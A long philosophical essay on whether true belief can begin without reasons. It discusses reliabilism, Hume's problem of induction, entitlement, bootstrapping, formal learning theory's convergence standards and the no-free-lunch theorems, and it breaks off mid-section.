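The trial-and-error account ends the regress with a more relevant feature of a belief than the day it was formed. The forager's chain of reasons stops at her belief that this berry is safe, which is trustworthy because fifteen years of sickness and changed habits produced it. Those years are a cause of the belief and need not be a further belief, so they don't need to be justified. Goldman's base clause stops the chain in the same way.

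Defenders of the account are thus foundationalists in structure. They can claim that the chain of reasons is neither endless nor circular, and that the point where it stops isn't arbitrary. Aristotle gives a similar sketch of how basic knowledge arises. All animals perceive, some retain their perceptions as memories, and repeated memories give rise to experience and the skill of the craftsman.

In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, BonJour (1978) argued that the externalist solution to the regress is an evasion. He held that for any supposedly basic belief, there must be an argument of this form: the belief has a certain feature, beliefs with that feature are very likely to be true, and so this belief is very likely to be true. A person who is justified in accepting both premises has a reason for her belief, so it isn't basic. Externalists say that the premises only have to be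 true. But people don't normally think a belief is justified just because there is a good argument for it that the believer doesn't know. BonJour compared the externalist to someone who stops a regress of causes by declaring that certain events don't need causes.

The comparison is partly unfair, because reliabilists don't excuse beliefs arbitrarily. They require beliefs to be reliably formed, which rules out wishful thinking and lucky guesses. They drop only the requirement that the believer know she meets this condition. BonJour keeps that requirement because he thinks that being justified is a matter of being responsible, and that it is irresponsible to accept something without a reason to think it true. That is a sensible demand to make of an adult who can ask herself whether she has such a reason. But it is hard to see how an infant could be irresponsible in this way, and her beliefs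 might still be mostly true.

### Hume on expectation and custom

The forager's history helps her with the next berry only if the next berry is like the earlier ones. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what reason anyone has to expect this. His example was bread. The bread I have eaten in the past nourished me, and I expect the next loaf to do the same, but these are two different claims. His argument that no reasoning leads from one to the other has four steps:

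1. Every argument is either a demonstration, whose conclusion nobody can deny without contradiction, or an argument from experience.
2. No demonstration will do, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Something that looks exactly like snow could taste of salt or burn like fire.
3. No argument from experience will do, because every such argument takes for granted that the future will resemble the past, which is the claim in need of support.
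4. So no argument supports the step from past to future.

Hume added that reasoning would draw the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred exactly like it, whereas people become confident only after many. This point is weaker than his main argument, because a hundred nourishing loaves rule out possibilities that one leaves open, such as that only one loaf in ten is nourishing. But they do so only if the loaves already eaten are a fair guide to the rest, which brings back the main argument.

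Hume also argued from the example of the child with the burned hand. If some ingenious reasoning did justify the child's caution, philosophers would have to search for it, so it couldn't be what persuades the child. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume concluded that the caution comes from custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, a person can no more help expecting heat from the next flame than help feeling love for a benefactor. He thought this was fortunate, since reason is slow, often mistaken and absent in early infancy, and so would be a poor basis for expectations on which survival depends.

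In *Of the Reason of Animals*, Hume extended the theory to other species. He described a horse that learns how high it can leap and an old greyhound that leaves the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. He wrote that learning from experience is itself "nothing but a species of instinct". People still surpass animals, he argued, partly because they remember and observe more, follow longer trains of consequences and learn from one another's conversation and books. Barrett (2023), in *Humean learning (how to learn)*, models custom as reinforcement learning, in which success strengthens the tendency to act in the same way again.

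Reliabilists can accept all of this. If nature remains regular, custom is a reliable process and the beliefs it produces are justified, whether or not anyone can prove that nature is regular. But reliabilists can't establish that nature will remain regular by pointing out that custom has worked so far. A gambler who always expects the opposite of what has happened before could defend his rule in the same way. After losing every bet, he could argue that the rule has always failed and is therefore bound to succeed. Both arguments rely on the rule they are meant to support. The mathematical no-free-lunch theorems describe a related limit on learners who assume nothing about the world.

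Hume's argument therefore counts against both accounts. Reasons can't be the original source of people's expectations, and a long record of trials doesn't guarantee the result of the next one.

### Can a cause support a belief?

Some philosophers argue that custom and perception cannot support beliefs if they only cause them. A blow to the head might cause a man to believe that the red berry is safe. The blow would explain his belief but give him no reason to hold it, even if the belief happened to be true.

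Sellars directed an argument of this kind against "the given", the idea that sensation supplies knowledge that doesn't depend on other knowledge. If sensing red is just an event in a person, like an itch, it isn't knowledge and can't be a premise for anything. If it is the awareness that something is red, the person must already have learned what it is for a thing to be red. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, concluded that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, because only a belief has the right logical relation to it. McDowell wrote that the given offers "exculpations where we wanted justifications". A woman who is pushed into a shop window isn't to blame for breaking it, but the push didn't give her a reason to break it. McDowell proposed that human experience is already conceptual and can therefore be a reason for belief.

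The argument works for a belief caused by a blow to the head. Perception differs from the blow because what the forager sees varies with the berry in front of her, and her belief varies with what she sees. Perception causes the belief, but it may also be a good sign that the belief is true. Sellars would say that it is a good sign only to somebody who knows about the connection. His followers have given a good argument that a person can't reason from a cause, but they haven't shown that a cause can't make a belief trustworthy.

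### Entitlement without reasons

The American philosopher Tyler Burge calls the standing that perceptual beliefs have on this view "entitlement". In *Entitlement*, he uses "warrant" for whatever makes a belief good enough to be a candidate for knowledge. He divides warrant into justification, which comes through reason, and entitlement, which doesn't. Entitlement is the main kind of warrant for beliefs formed directly from perception. A young child who sees a ball can be entitled to believe that a ball is there, although she couldn't defend the belief and may not have the idea of a reliable sense.

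The entitlement requires that the belief come from a competence that tends, and not by accident, to connect beliefs of that kind with the things they are about. A high rate of success isn't always enough for knowledge. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a bag are red has warrant to believe that the first ball drawn will be red, but she may not know it, even if she is right. Entitlement is enough, however, to make a true perceptual belief knowledge unless something unusual interferes.

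Burge thinks philosophers were wrong to take science and mathematics as their model of all knowledge. Testing, cross-checking and reflection enrich what people know, but they come later and build on perception. He also thinks people can know that there is a ball on the floor without first refuting the sceptic. A follower of Sextus will think he dismisses the sceptic too quickly, but the regress argument depends on step 1, which does not apply to the kind of good standing Burge describes.

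Littlejohn (2017), in *How and Why Knowledge is First*, goes further and argues that reasons could not come first. His argument is roughly this:

1. The reasons a person has are facts that she has in mind when she believes, feels or acts.
2. She has a fact in mind in this way only if she knows it.
3. So before she knows anything, she has no reasons, and her first knowledge can't rest on them.

Littlejohn supports the first premise with explanations such as "You went to the store because you were out of gin", which is true only if you were out of gin. He also turns Davidson's argument against Davidson, arguing that beliefs, considered as states of mind, don't have logical relations either. Logical relations hold between the contents of beliefs, so a person reasons from the fact that the gin has run out, not from her state of believing it.

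The second premise is the one to doubt. Beddor counts the look of a wall as a reason for Lori's belief that it is red, and the look is an experience she has before she knows the wall's colour. Littlejohn would answer that an experience is an event and that Lori doesn't reason from an event. The unreflective responses that Melis and Blakey discuss suggest another way to resist him, since a creature might adjust its beliefs to evidence without reasoning from anything. If "reason" covers such cases, reasons can be present from the start, but they are much more basic than the reasons Sellars had in mind.

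Burge and Littlejohn both allow that creatures can have knowledge without defending their beliefs. Littlejohn grants that a dog may know it is time for dinner, but leaves open whether its belief is justified.

### Easy knowledge

If perception can give knowledge to a person who has no idea whether it is reliable, she seems able to use it to learn that it is reliable. Around 2000 the philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen argued that this makes it far too easy to know that perception is reliable.

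Suppose that Mara has normal colour vision but has never considered whether she can trust it. She takes a hundred coloured cards and looks at them one by one:

1. The first card looks red, and she believes that it is red. Her vision is reliable, so the belief is justified.
2. She also notices that she has judged the card to be red, so she concludes that her judgement was correct.
3. She does the same with the other 99 cards and counts a hundred correct judgements out of a hundred.
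4. She infers that her colour vision is reliable.

Goldman's two clauses allow this. Looking at cards is a reliable process. Inferring reliability from a hundred successes usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, so the recursive clause covers the last step. But Mara has learned nothing, because she checked her judgements only against themselves.

To put the defect in terms of probability, suppose that one person in ten is colour-blind without knowing it. A colour-blind person who follows Mara's procedure will also score a hundred out of a hundred. Since the perfect score is certain either way, the odds that Mara's vision is normal are nine to one both before and after the test.

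Now suppose Mara is given twenty tomatoes that differ only in colour, ten of them ripe and ten unripe. She picks out the ten that look red and then tastes them all. If her vision is normal, she will sort them correctly. If she can't see the difference and must guess, she has one chance in 184,756 of sorting them perfectly. A perfect result would raise the odds that her vision is normal to more than a million to one. Tasting the tomatoes can show that she is wrong because their taste doesn't depend on her verdict about their colour.

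Philosophers have offered several replies to the problem:

- *Require knowledge of reliability first.* On this view Mara's eyes can't give her knowledge until she knows that they are reliable. This stops the card trick, but it also brings back the regress, because she would have to learn about her eyes from some other source, whose reliability she would have to know already.
- *Judge the whole procedure.* A reliabilist can say that the relevant process is "testing a source against itself", which gives every source full marks, however bad it is. This reply seems right about Mara, but it depends on choosing that description of the process, and so runs into the generality problem.
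- *Distinguish two levels.* Ernest Sosa holds that reliable perception gives people the kind of knowledge that animals have, and that human knowledge is better because it is more coherent and can answer questions about itself. Mara could know the colours at the lower level and gain the higher kind by fitting her vision into a wider picture of the world. The cards would add little to that picture and the tomatoes a good deal.
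- *Separate being entitled from being able to prove it.* Burge argues that accepting entitlement doesn't commit anyone to checking reliability in this unacceptable way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds none of the available solutions fully satisfactory. It distinguishes Mara, who is merely ignorant about her vision, from someone who has begun to doubt it. If a doctor tells Mara that she may be colour-blind, the cards clearly can't restore her confidence. The case where she has no doubts is the difficult one.

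The tomato test also has a limit, because Mara relies on her sense of taste and her belief that ripe tomatoes are sweeter, and she would need other sources to check those. She can test each of her abilities against the others, but she can't test them all without relying on some of them. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, noted that people check even their reasoning by considering how often it has been right or wrong. They have to use their reasoning to compile that record.

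### The order of support and the order of learning

BonJour warned that the regress concerns which beliefs support which, not which came first. A person can find support today for something she has believed since childhood, so the regress argument by itself can't show that a child's first beliefs lack reasons. It shows that, unless the chain of reasons is endless, not every belief can get its justification from a separate and already justified belief, and a coherentist can accept this.

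Hume gives the strongest argument that true belief can't begin with reasons. Infants and animals expect things before they can argue, and adults who do argue find no argument from past to future that doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. Burge adds that such early beliefs may still be warranted. Littlejohn's argument would settle the question if it succeeded, but it depends on his premise that people have only the reasons they know. Even Klein, who thinks the best beliefs need an endless series of reasons, grants that a belief must also have the right kind of cause to be knowledge.

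The bootstrapping problem is the best argument that trial and error can't be the only source of true belief. Learning from failure may have made the forager reliable, but it doesn't show her how reliable she is or where her skill stops working. To find that out, she has to treat her own judgements as evidence and compare them with something else. Trial and error is also limited because, as Burge points out, a belief can be useful and false, or true and harmful. A learner who is corrected only by bad results may keep a useful falsehood. A forager who avoids a whole family of plants because one of them is poisonous never gets sick from them, and never discovers that the others are safe.

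In his dissertation, *Reason Dethroned; Knowledge Regained* (1991), Moore accepts Hume's result about induction and extends it to every belief. He still thinks a merely reliable belief lacks one benefit of knowledge, which is that other people can easily be brought to share it. He therefore proposes a mixed theory, which he calls bilevel reliabilism, and argues that the practice of giving reasons survives because it promotes useful beliefs that can be shared in this way.

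The forager who moves to a valley where a poisonous berry looks like the edible one could discover her mistake by eating it, or a neighbour could warn her that she can't reliably identify berries there. The warning can save her only if she can treat it as a reason to distrust her own judgment. Experiments are needed to find out whether young children can do the same.

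## What a learner can be guaranteed in the long run

Hume found no argument from past cases to the next one that was not circular. Peirce accepted that any expectation may fail, but he thought that a person who keeps testing her expectations can be sure of correcting her errors in the long run. He imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise a few times and guesses that it will rise every half-day for ever. The Greek makes predictions from this guess, finds that they come true, and provisionally accepts it. Peirce thought the Greek was justified in doing so because his method, if he persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into".

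In *Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Hanti Lin emphasizes the word "must". Peirce wanted a guarantee that covers every situation the Greek regards as possible, not just a method that happens to work in the actual world. If the tide ever fails, the Greek will see it fail and give up his belief, and if it never fails, his belief is already true.

Reichenbach made an argument of this kind more exact in 1938. Suppose someone keeps tossing a coin and wants to know what share of the tosses will be heads in the long run. If the share settles towards some value, and she always guesses the share she has seen so far, her guesses will eventually come as close to that value as she likes and stay there, because that is what settling means. If the share never settles, there is no value for any method to find.

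In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam and the learning theorist Mark Gold extended the idea to questions with exact answers. Putnam studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times and that succeed if their last answer is right. Suppose the question is whether a computer program will ever stop running. A procedure can run the program, answer "no" while it runs, and change to "yes" if it stops. This procedure changes its answer at most once and always ends up right, although computer scientists have proved that no program can answer every such question correctly if it may answer only once. Gold considered a learner who hears sentences of an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses settle on the right language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002)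 traces the mathematical study of such learners to Putnam and Gold.

### The raven problem

The standard example is the question of whether all ravens are black, which has the same structure as the Greek's question about the tide. Lin specifies it in three parts:

- Hypotheses: "yes, all ravens are black" and "no, not all of them are".
- Evidence: the colours of ravens that the learner observes one at a time.
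- Background assumption: either all ravens are black, or a learner who went on observing for ever would sooner or later see one that isn't.

Each infinite sequence of observations that fits the background assumption represents a possible world. The sequence describes only what a learner would see if she kept observing, so the idea doesn't require a learner who lives forever.

A learning rule for this problem is a function that takes any finite list of observations and outputs "yes", "no" or a question mark, which stands for suspending judgement. The table shows what four rules output at the start of a sequence.

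| Rule | 1 black | 2 black | 3 black | 3 black, then 1 white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Delayed induction | ? | ? | yes | no |
| Scepticism | ? | ? | ? | no |
| Induction with a lapse | yes | no | yes | no |

If only black ravens appear after the third, scepticism gives the question mark for ever and the other three rules give "yes" for ever. Once a white raven has appeared, all four rules give "no" permanently.

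### Three standards for a learning rule

A learner would like her rule to meet as high a standard as possible. Lin defines three properties that a rule might have:

- Uniform convergence: there is a number n such that, in every possible world, the rule gives the true answer after n or more observations.
- Pointwise convergence: in every possible world, there is a number n such that the rule gives the true answer after n or more observations.
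- Stability: in every possible world, once the rule has given the true answer, it never gives anything else.

The definitions of uniform and pointwise convergence differ only in the order of their opening phrases. Uniform convergence is like promising that there is a date by which every patient will have recovered, while pointwise convergence is like promising that every patient will recover some day.

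No rule for the raven problem converges uniformly. Suppose one did, and gave the right answer in every world from the 100th raven on. In the world where all ravens are black, it would have to answer "yes" after 100 black ravens. It would then also answer "yes" after 100 ravens in a world where the first 100 are black and the 101st is white, because the evidence up to that point is the same, but in that world "yes" is false. The same argument works for any other number.

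Ordinary induction converges pointwise. If all ravens are black, the rule is right from the beginning. If the first non-black raven is the 40th, the rule is right from the 40th observation onwards. Delayed induction and induction with a lapse also converge pointwise. Scepticism never leads to a false belief, but it does not converge pointwise, because it never gives the true answer when all ravens are black.

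### Carnap's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected to Reichenbach in 1945 that long-run standards don't constrain what to believe now. A rule that answers "no" after each of the first million black ravens and follows ordinary induction from then on still converges pointwise. Because a person observes only finitely many ravens, pointwise convergence permits any belief at every moment of that person's life.

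Lin's general principle, which builds on Putnam's work, is that a learning rule is justified only if it meets the highest standard of convergence that any rule can meet in the problem at hand. In the raven problem, no rule can achieve uniform convergence, but ordinary induction does better than pointwise convergence alone because it is also stable.

Induction with a lapse is not stable. Suppose the first three ravens are black and the fourth is white, so the true answer is "no". The rule gives "yes" after the first raven, which is false, and "no" after the second, which is true. After the third raven it goes back to "yes", so it has to return to "no" when the white raven appears.

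Every rule that goes against the evidence in this way has the same defect if it also converges:

1. Suppose that a rule gives "no" after some number of ravens, all of them black.
2. To converge in the all-black world, it must give "yes" after some larger number of black ravens.
3. There is a possible world in which the very next raven is white. In that world "no" was true all along.
4. The rule therefore had the truth in that world and dropped it, so it is not stable.

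So a rule that is both convergent and stable can never answer "no" while the learner has seen only black ravens, whether one or a million. A requirement on how answers at different times fit together thus restricts what the learner may believe at a given time.

### How much the reply achieves

Many rules are stable, including delayed induction and a rule that suspends judgement until the millionth raven. Speed is a reason to prefer ordinary induction. No stable, convergent rule reaches the truth earlier than ordinary induction in any world, and slower ones reach it later if all ravens are black. But by these standards a learner should conclude from a single black raven that all ravens are black, which seems rash. This is because the standards don't count temporary false belief as a harm, though it would matter to someone about to stake her life on the colour of the next raven.

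The argument also needs a reason to value stability. Plato gives one in the *Meno*, where Socrates says that true opinions are worth little while they are liable to run away. But losing a truth that one will later recover may not seem very serious, and a critic who sees it that way can maintain Carnap's objection.

An example by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raises a further difficulty. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before a certain time and blue if they don't. There is one grue hypothesis for each time at which the colour might switch. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or one of the grue hypotheses is true, and the learner wants to know which. One rule predicts after each of the first three green emeralds that the next will be blue, and then adopts "all emeralds are green". This rule makes three predictions against the evidence,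 but it never abandons a truth, because the evidence has already refuted each grue hypothesis it gives up. The same could happen with ravens if the learner asked when the first non-black one would appear instead of whether one would. So whether stability answers Carnap depends on how finely the learner divides up the possibilities.

A stricter standard deals with this case by counting every change of hypothesis, including changes from one false hypothesis to another. A rule that adopts "all green" as long as the emeralds are green changes hypothesis at most once, if a blue one appears. A rule that adopts a grue hypothesis after green emeralds may have to change twice, first to "all green" if the emeralds continue to be green, and again if a blue one then appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar analysis works in particle physics. The only rule that minimizes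 changes of hypothesis adopts the conservation laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. Its predictions agree exactly with those of laws that physicists accept, such as the conservation of electric charge. This is some evidence that the standard picks out inferences people already respect. But with other sets of possible hypotheses, the same standard favours projecting "grue", so it does not show that green is the natural colour to expect.

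### When the evidence depends on chance

Peirce also considered an urn that contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion. The learner repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. An unlucky learner could draw a misleading sample however long she continued, so no rule is certain to settle on the truth. Peirce asked for something weaker, which statisticians now call consistency. A rule is consistent if, for any margin of error and any probability below 1, enough draws will make its guess at least that likely to fall within that margin of the true proportion.

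Estimating that the proportion of white balls in the urn equals the proportion drawn so far meets this standard, by the law of large numbers. About 400 draws give a 95 per cent chance of coming within five percentage points of the truth, whatever the proportion in the urn. In other problems, no fixed number of observations is enough. In *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), Lin gives the example of estimating the average of a bell-shaped distribution whose spread is unknown. However many observations the learner makes, the spread might be so large that she needs more.

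Carnap's objection applies here too. A rule that guesses "half" for the first thousand draws, whatever their colours, and then starts to follow the observed proportion is still consistent. Konstantin Genin, a philosopher of statistics, has proposed a counterpart of stability for choosing between hypotheses. He requires that the chance of giving the true answer never fall by more than a small amount as the sample grows. Suppose a vaccine works, and a trial with 1,000 patients has a 90 per cent chance of finding that it does, but a trial with 1,500 patients, analysed by the same method, has only an 80 per cent chance. The larger trial would be more likely to miss the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that commonly used statistical methods can produce such reversals.

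Genin's requirement restricts what a rule can do in the short run. Suppose a rule for judging whether a coin is exactly fair declares it unfair during the first ten tosses, whatever happens, and uses a good test from then on. If the coin is very slightly biased, the rule is certain to be right during those ten tosses. But the rule must also converge to the truth when the coin is fair, so after enough tosses it will almost certainly declare a fair coin fair. A coin with a small enough bias behaves in nearly the same way, so the rule will almost certainly call that coin fair too. The rule's chance of being right about the biased coin has then fallen from certainty to almost nothing. Genin's requirement forbids such a drop, so it rules out starting with the more complicated hypothesis, that the coin is unfair.

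The reply to Carnap is weaker for estimates, such as the proportion in the urn. Statisticians often reject a rule if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. The rule that guesses "half" for a thousand draws passes this test during those draws, because no rule does better if the proportion is a half. Statisticians could exclude it by requiring that overestimates and underestimates balance out for every size of sample. But that would oblige someone who has drawn only one ball, a white one, to guess that all the balls are white, and in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism* (2024), Lin acknowledges that the requirement is controversial.

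### Judging a rule from the inside

Lin's main claim in that paper is that this way of judging methods is both reliabilist and internalist, a combination that many philosophers have thought impossible. Goldman's reliabilism is externalist because it depends on how reliable a process actually is, which a believer may be unable to find out.

Suppose a scientist wants to test the hypothesis that at least half of the marbles in an urn are red. She decides to draw five marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next, and to reject the hypothesis if none is red. If exactly half are red, the chance that she will wrongly reject it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. If more than half are red, the chance is smaller. Statisticians call a test good only if, within some range of possible worlds, the chance of a wrong rejection is low in every world where the hypothesis is true. Lin proposes that the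 range should contain exactly the worlds that fit the scientist's background assumptions. The scientist might assume, for example, that there are 100 marbles and that she has stirred them well enough for each to have an equal chance at every draw.

This evaluation is reliabilist because it scores the test by how often it would go wrong, and internalist because the scientist can carry it out by deduction from what she already assumes. Suppose somebody has rigged the urn so that the red marbles stay at the bottom. The test will often go wrong, and on an externalist view she isn't justified in using it. On Lin's internalist view she is, because the test is reliable in every world her assumptions leave open. For the same reason, Vicki, the woman in the vat, is as justified as her duplicate Norma, provided they make the same assumptions. Lin does not claim that this is the only legitimate kind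 of justification. If the test were evaluated only in the actual world, or in all the worlds that fit what the scientist knows, the same mathematics would describe an externalist standard, and Lin thinks both kinds are useful.

### Is convergence a reason to believe?

A follower of Sellars would welcome a reliabilist who lets the scientist defend her method with an argument. But it is less clear that this argument also gives her a reason for any particular belief, since a reason for a belief has to count in favour of its truth.

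Suppose a learner has seen ten black ravens and believes by ordinary induction that all ravens are black. The proof that her rule converges gives her a reason to use the rule, but it contains no information about ravens. She could have given the proof before she saw any, and it would still be sound if the eleventh were white. Her reason to believe that all ravens are black, if she has one, is the ten black ravens. The proof explains why she should generalize from them rather than suspend judgement forever or expect a white one.

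On this view, convergence determines which observations count as reasons for which beliefs. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) builds this connection into its definition of an inductive reason. An agent has an inductive reason to believe a proposition if, after affirming it in the light of true evidence, she can go on to settle the question in the limit. She must do this with as few changes of mind as possible, and with no more than she is willing to make. Ten black ravens would then be a reason to believe that all ravens are black for someone who can accept one change of mind, but not for someone who can accept none. Whether someone has a reason then seems to depend partly on her temperament, which is odd if reasons are supposed to indicate what is true.

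Defining reasons in this way would narrow the disagreement between the two accounts but not end it. The forager may follow a rule that converges, but she has never stated it or asked what it assumes. A reliabilist can say that she benefits from it anyway, while many internalists will say that her belief is not justified until she can, at least in principle, carry out the evaluation. The scientist uses assumptions as premises of her deduction, and if each assumption needs a reason, the regress of reasons begins again. Lin leaves open how assumptions come to be justified and suggests that it may depend on the context of the inquiry.

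### Convergence and the value of rationality

Convergence may also help to explain why someone who wants true beliefs should care about being rational. Ye proposes in *Permissivism, the Value of Rationality, and a Convergence-Theoretic Epistemology* that rational degrees of belief are better at converging to the truth. A more common explanation is that rational degrees of belief can be expected to be more accurate. But people have to judge this from their own point of view, and on the usual measures of accuracy any coherent person expects her own degrees of belief to be the most accurate, so this explanation gives an irrational person no reason to change.

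Suppose you are 30 per cent confident of some claim, your friend Hanna is 90 per cent confident, and your friend Leo gives it no chance. You will expect Leo's opinion to be more accurate than Hanna's, since it is closer to yours. But if they both revise their opinions by the rules of probability, Hanna can correct herself if she is wrong, whereas Leo will stay at zero whatever evidence he receives.

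Ye applies this idea to two people watching ravens. After n black ravens, an inductivist's confidence that all ravens are black is 1 − 1/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight and 99 per cent after 98. A counterinductivist's confidence is 1/3 − 1/(n + 4), which is 25 per cent after eight and never reaches a third. Both become certain that not all ravens are black when they see one that isn't, so both converge on the truth in every world with such a raven. If all ravens are black, only the inductivist converges. The counterinductivist can also follow this proof, because it relies only on deduction.

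But the proof may not change her mind. If the first white raven is the thousandth, she will have been closer to the truth than the inductivist for 999 observations. She thinks a world with a white raven is at least twice as likely as one without, so her method does better in the short run in the case she considers more probable. Ye's argument should persuade her only if she cares enough about eventually reaching the truth to accept being further from it in the meantime.

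The economist John Maynard Keynes remarked that in the long run we are all dead. Ye replies that philosophers defend many other principles by appealing to what would happen in situations nobody will face. For example, they argue that a person with incoherent degrees of belief would lose money to a clever bookmaker, and it seems wrong to dismiss that argument just because no such bookmaker exists. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the long run is irrelevant. But it doesn't show that a method that does well in the long run is good enough for a short life, and Ye accepts that theories of short-term accuracy may also be needed.

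Ye also uses convergence to argue that two people can rationally respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose that emeralds are either all green or all grue, and that the one examined next Friday will settle the matter. A cautious learner who waits until Friday will never have to change her mind. A bolder learner who concludes now that emeralds are green reaches the truth sooner if she is right, but has to change her mind once if she is wrong. If no single trade-off between speed and steadiness is best, both are rational.

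### Where the guarantee stops

None of these theorems guarantees that the learner will know when she has reached the truth. The American philosopher William James made the same point by saying that no bell tolls when we do. In the raven problem, one white raven would make her certain that not all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens would make her certain that they all are.

Sometimes a learner can't become certain of either of two hypotheses. Suppose she knows that all swans are white with finitely many exceptions, or that all are black with finitely many exceptions. Any swan she sees could be an exception, so no observation refutes either hypothesis. If she adopts one and waits for a refutation, she may be wrong for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that works, which is to switch to the other hypothesis whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans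 seen so far have the other colour. Since the exceptions eventually run out, the rule settles on the truth. She can correct her belief as the balance of evidence shifts, even though no observation refutes it.

The rule depends on the assumption that one of the two colours has only finitely many swans. If she drops this assumption and asks whether the number of black swans she would see is finite or infinite, no rule can guarantee success. For any rule, we can construct a sequence on which it fails. The sequence starts with white swans and continues until the rule gives the answer "finite", which it must do at some point, since otherwise it would fail in the world where all the remaining swans are white. Then one black swan appears, followed by white ones until the rule gives "finite" again, and so on. The sequence contains infinitely many black swans, but the rule keeps returning to the wrong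 answer. Gold used a similar argument to show that a learner who hears only correct sentences can't be sure of identifying the language if it may be any finite set of sentences or an infinite language that includes all of those sets.

The background assumption in the raven problem is also open to doubt, because there might be white ravens that always hide from observers. A learner in that world would receive the same evidence as one in the all-black world, so no rule can converge in both. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) addresses a version of the problem that includes this possibility. As Ye describes the result, a rule that converges stably in as many worlds as possible must still use ordinary induction. But a defence of induction needs more than a count of worlds. A rule that always answers "no" fails only in the all-black world, and ordinary induction fails only in the world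 of hidden ravens, so the defence also needs a reason to think one of these failures is worse.

A learner can also hide evidence from herself, which may seem less far-fetched than hidden ravens. A forager who avoids a whole family of plants because one of them is poisonous has no guarantee of being corrected, however long she forages, because the guarantee holds only for a learner who would eventually meet the counterexample.

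## Why a learner needs some starting assumptions

Rules that settle on the truth about ravens work only because the learner assumes something about which worlds are possible. A small example shows why she can't drop such assumptions and let the evidence decide everything.

Suppose five kinds of berry grow in a valley, each either safe or poisonous. A newcomer has tried three kinds and found them all safe. She has to predict the other two, and she assumes nothing about any connection between the kinds. Four possibilities for those two fit what she knows. The table shows how many of her predictions would be right in each.

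| Fourth and fifth kinds | She predicts "safe, safe" | She predicts "poisonous, poisonous" | She predicts "safe, poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| safe, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| poisonous, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each column has four correct predictions out of eight, so every way of predicting is right half the time on average. Trying more kinds wouldn't change this. If there were a thousand kinds and she had found 999 of them safe, two possibilities would remain for the last kind, and "safe" would be right in one of them.

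### The no-free-lunch theorems

The same counting works for questions with more than two answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner knows that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 becomes 0. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits the data, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and the same number of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

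In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results of this kind for machine learning, and computer scientists call them the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. People often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing them on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. By Wolpert's reasoning, keeping the one that does worst has just as much formal justification.

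Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reject this conclusion because the average gives every completion the same probability. Someone who accepts those probabilities already believes that the first three berries carry no information about the other two. No rule learns because she has assumed that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that as many weightings of the possibilities favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this counts the weightings equally, which repeats the original assumption, this time about weightings rather than completions.

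They think a weaker claim still holds. For any learning rule that uses only the data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, which is what a learner assumes or prefers before seeing evidence. This bias determines how she generalizes from the evidence. For example, a newcomer who expects the berries in a valley to be alike will do well if all five are safe and badly if the last two are poisonous.

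Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to Hume's point that no deductive argument can show that the future will resemble the past. In *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, Lauc (2018) argues that they correspond instead to Goodman's problem about "grue". The example of the 19 numbers supports Lauc's comparison, because both formulas extend a pattern in the data and the learner must choose which pattern to extend.

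### Putnam's construction

Putnam published a result in 1963 that doesn't depend on averages. He was criticizing Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, but his construction works against any prediction rule that a computer can carry out:

1. Ask the rule for its first prediction, and let the opposite happen.
2. Tell the rule what happened, ask for its next prediction, and again let the opposite happen.
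3. Continue in this way for ever.

The rule is wrong every time. But since a computer can run the rule, it can also generate the sequence, and a second rule that does so will predict every term correctly.

Suppose a rule predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and "yes" when there is a tie. We can defeat it with a sequence in which every outcome is the opposite of the prediction. The rule first predicts "yes", so the first outcome is "no". It then predicts "no", so the second outcome is "yes", which produces another tie. The sequence therefore alternates between "no" and "yes" forever, a pattern a child could learn to predict. Someone could improve the rule so that it detects alternation, but a computer could run the improved rule too, and so could generate another sequence that contradicts each of its predictions.

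Putnam showed that no computable rule eventually learns to predict every computable pattern. For any computable rule, his construction gives a sequence that repeatedly goes against the rule's predictions. This is no evidence that the forager will meet such a sequence, because whether a berry is poisonous doesn't depend on what she expects. An opponent in a guessing game might produce one if he knew her rule.

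### What a learner gains from a list of hypotheses

A learner who can narrow down the possibilities is much better off. Suppose she has a finite list of hypotheses, H, one of which is true. She sees examples drawn independently at random from the same source as the cases where she will later rely on her belief, and she adopts any hypothesis in H that fits them all. How many examples does she need so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, her hypothesis is wrong in no more than a share ε of cases?

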